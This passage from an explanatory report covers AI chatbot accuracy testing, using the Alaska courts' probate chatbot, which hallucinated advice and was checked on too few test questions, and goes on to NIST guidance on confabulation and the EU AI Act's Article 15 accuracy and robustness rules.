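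Alaska's courts had more trouble with a chatbot meant to guide people through probate, the legal process for passing on a dead person's property. Runyon (2025) reports in *Chatbots for justice* that the courts had compared an OpenAI model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for accuracy and tone but had not yet chosen between them. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, told NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) that the chatbot hallucinated "regardless of the model". It was supposed to use only the court's documents, but it advised people looking for legal help to try the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has no law schools.

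The courts wrote 91 test questions, but running and marking them took too long, so they cut the set to 16. These included questions the chatbot had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that people were likely to ask often. This set is sensible for checking whether old mistakes return, but far too small for estimating an error rate. If the chatbot made no errors on 16 randomly chosen questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 17%, compared with about 3% if it made none on all 91.

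Stacey Marz, who runs administration for the court system, said the chatbot needed to be 100% accurate because a wrong answer could seriously harm a family. No model is likely to meet that standard, and no practical test could prove that one had. The courts instead lowered their expectations. Marz had hoped the chatbot would match the help that staff give by phone, but told NBC News that she was not confident it could. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, reports that the courts released it in January 2026, after a project planned for three months had taken well over a year.

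### What official guidance asks for

NIST's profile uses the term "confabulation" for hallucination and defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. This is close to the firm's calculation, which multiplies the number of wrong answers by their cost. The profile recommends considering benchmark results when choosing a model to use with retrieved documents, but warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also recommends that organisations check the sources a system cites before and after deployment.

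NIST advises organisations to reassess the risks when they adapt a model to a new domain. It also suggests a warning system that detects when people start using a model in a domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold. For the insurance firm, that could be an alert when the share of questions about ships passes a set level. People who developed the model should not run the feedback exercises, and organisations should document the risks they can't measure.

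NIST doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so each organisation has to choose its own. NIST is also revising the broader framework behind the profile, and in early 2026 it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about running benchmark tests.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rule on accuracy and robustness applies only to systems that it classes as high-risk. That class includes systems that help set prices for life or health insurance, but probably not an assistant that looks up documents for staff. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It also requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Such a plan could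 include sending a question to the help desk when the model abstains.

These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as insurance pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a numerical threshold or specify a metric, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

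Suppliers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. A buyer should also ask for separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions.
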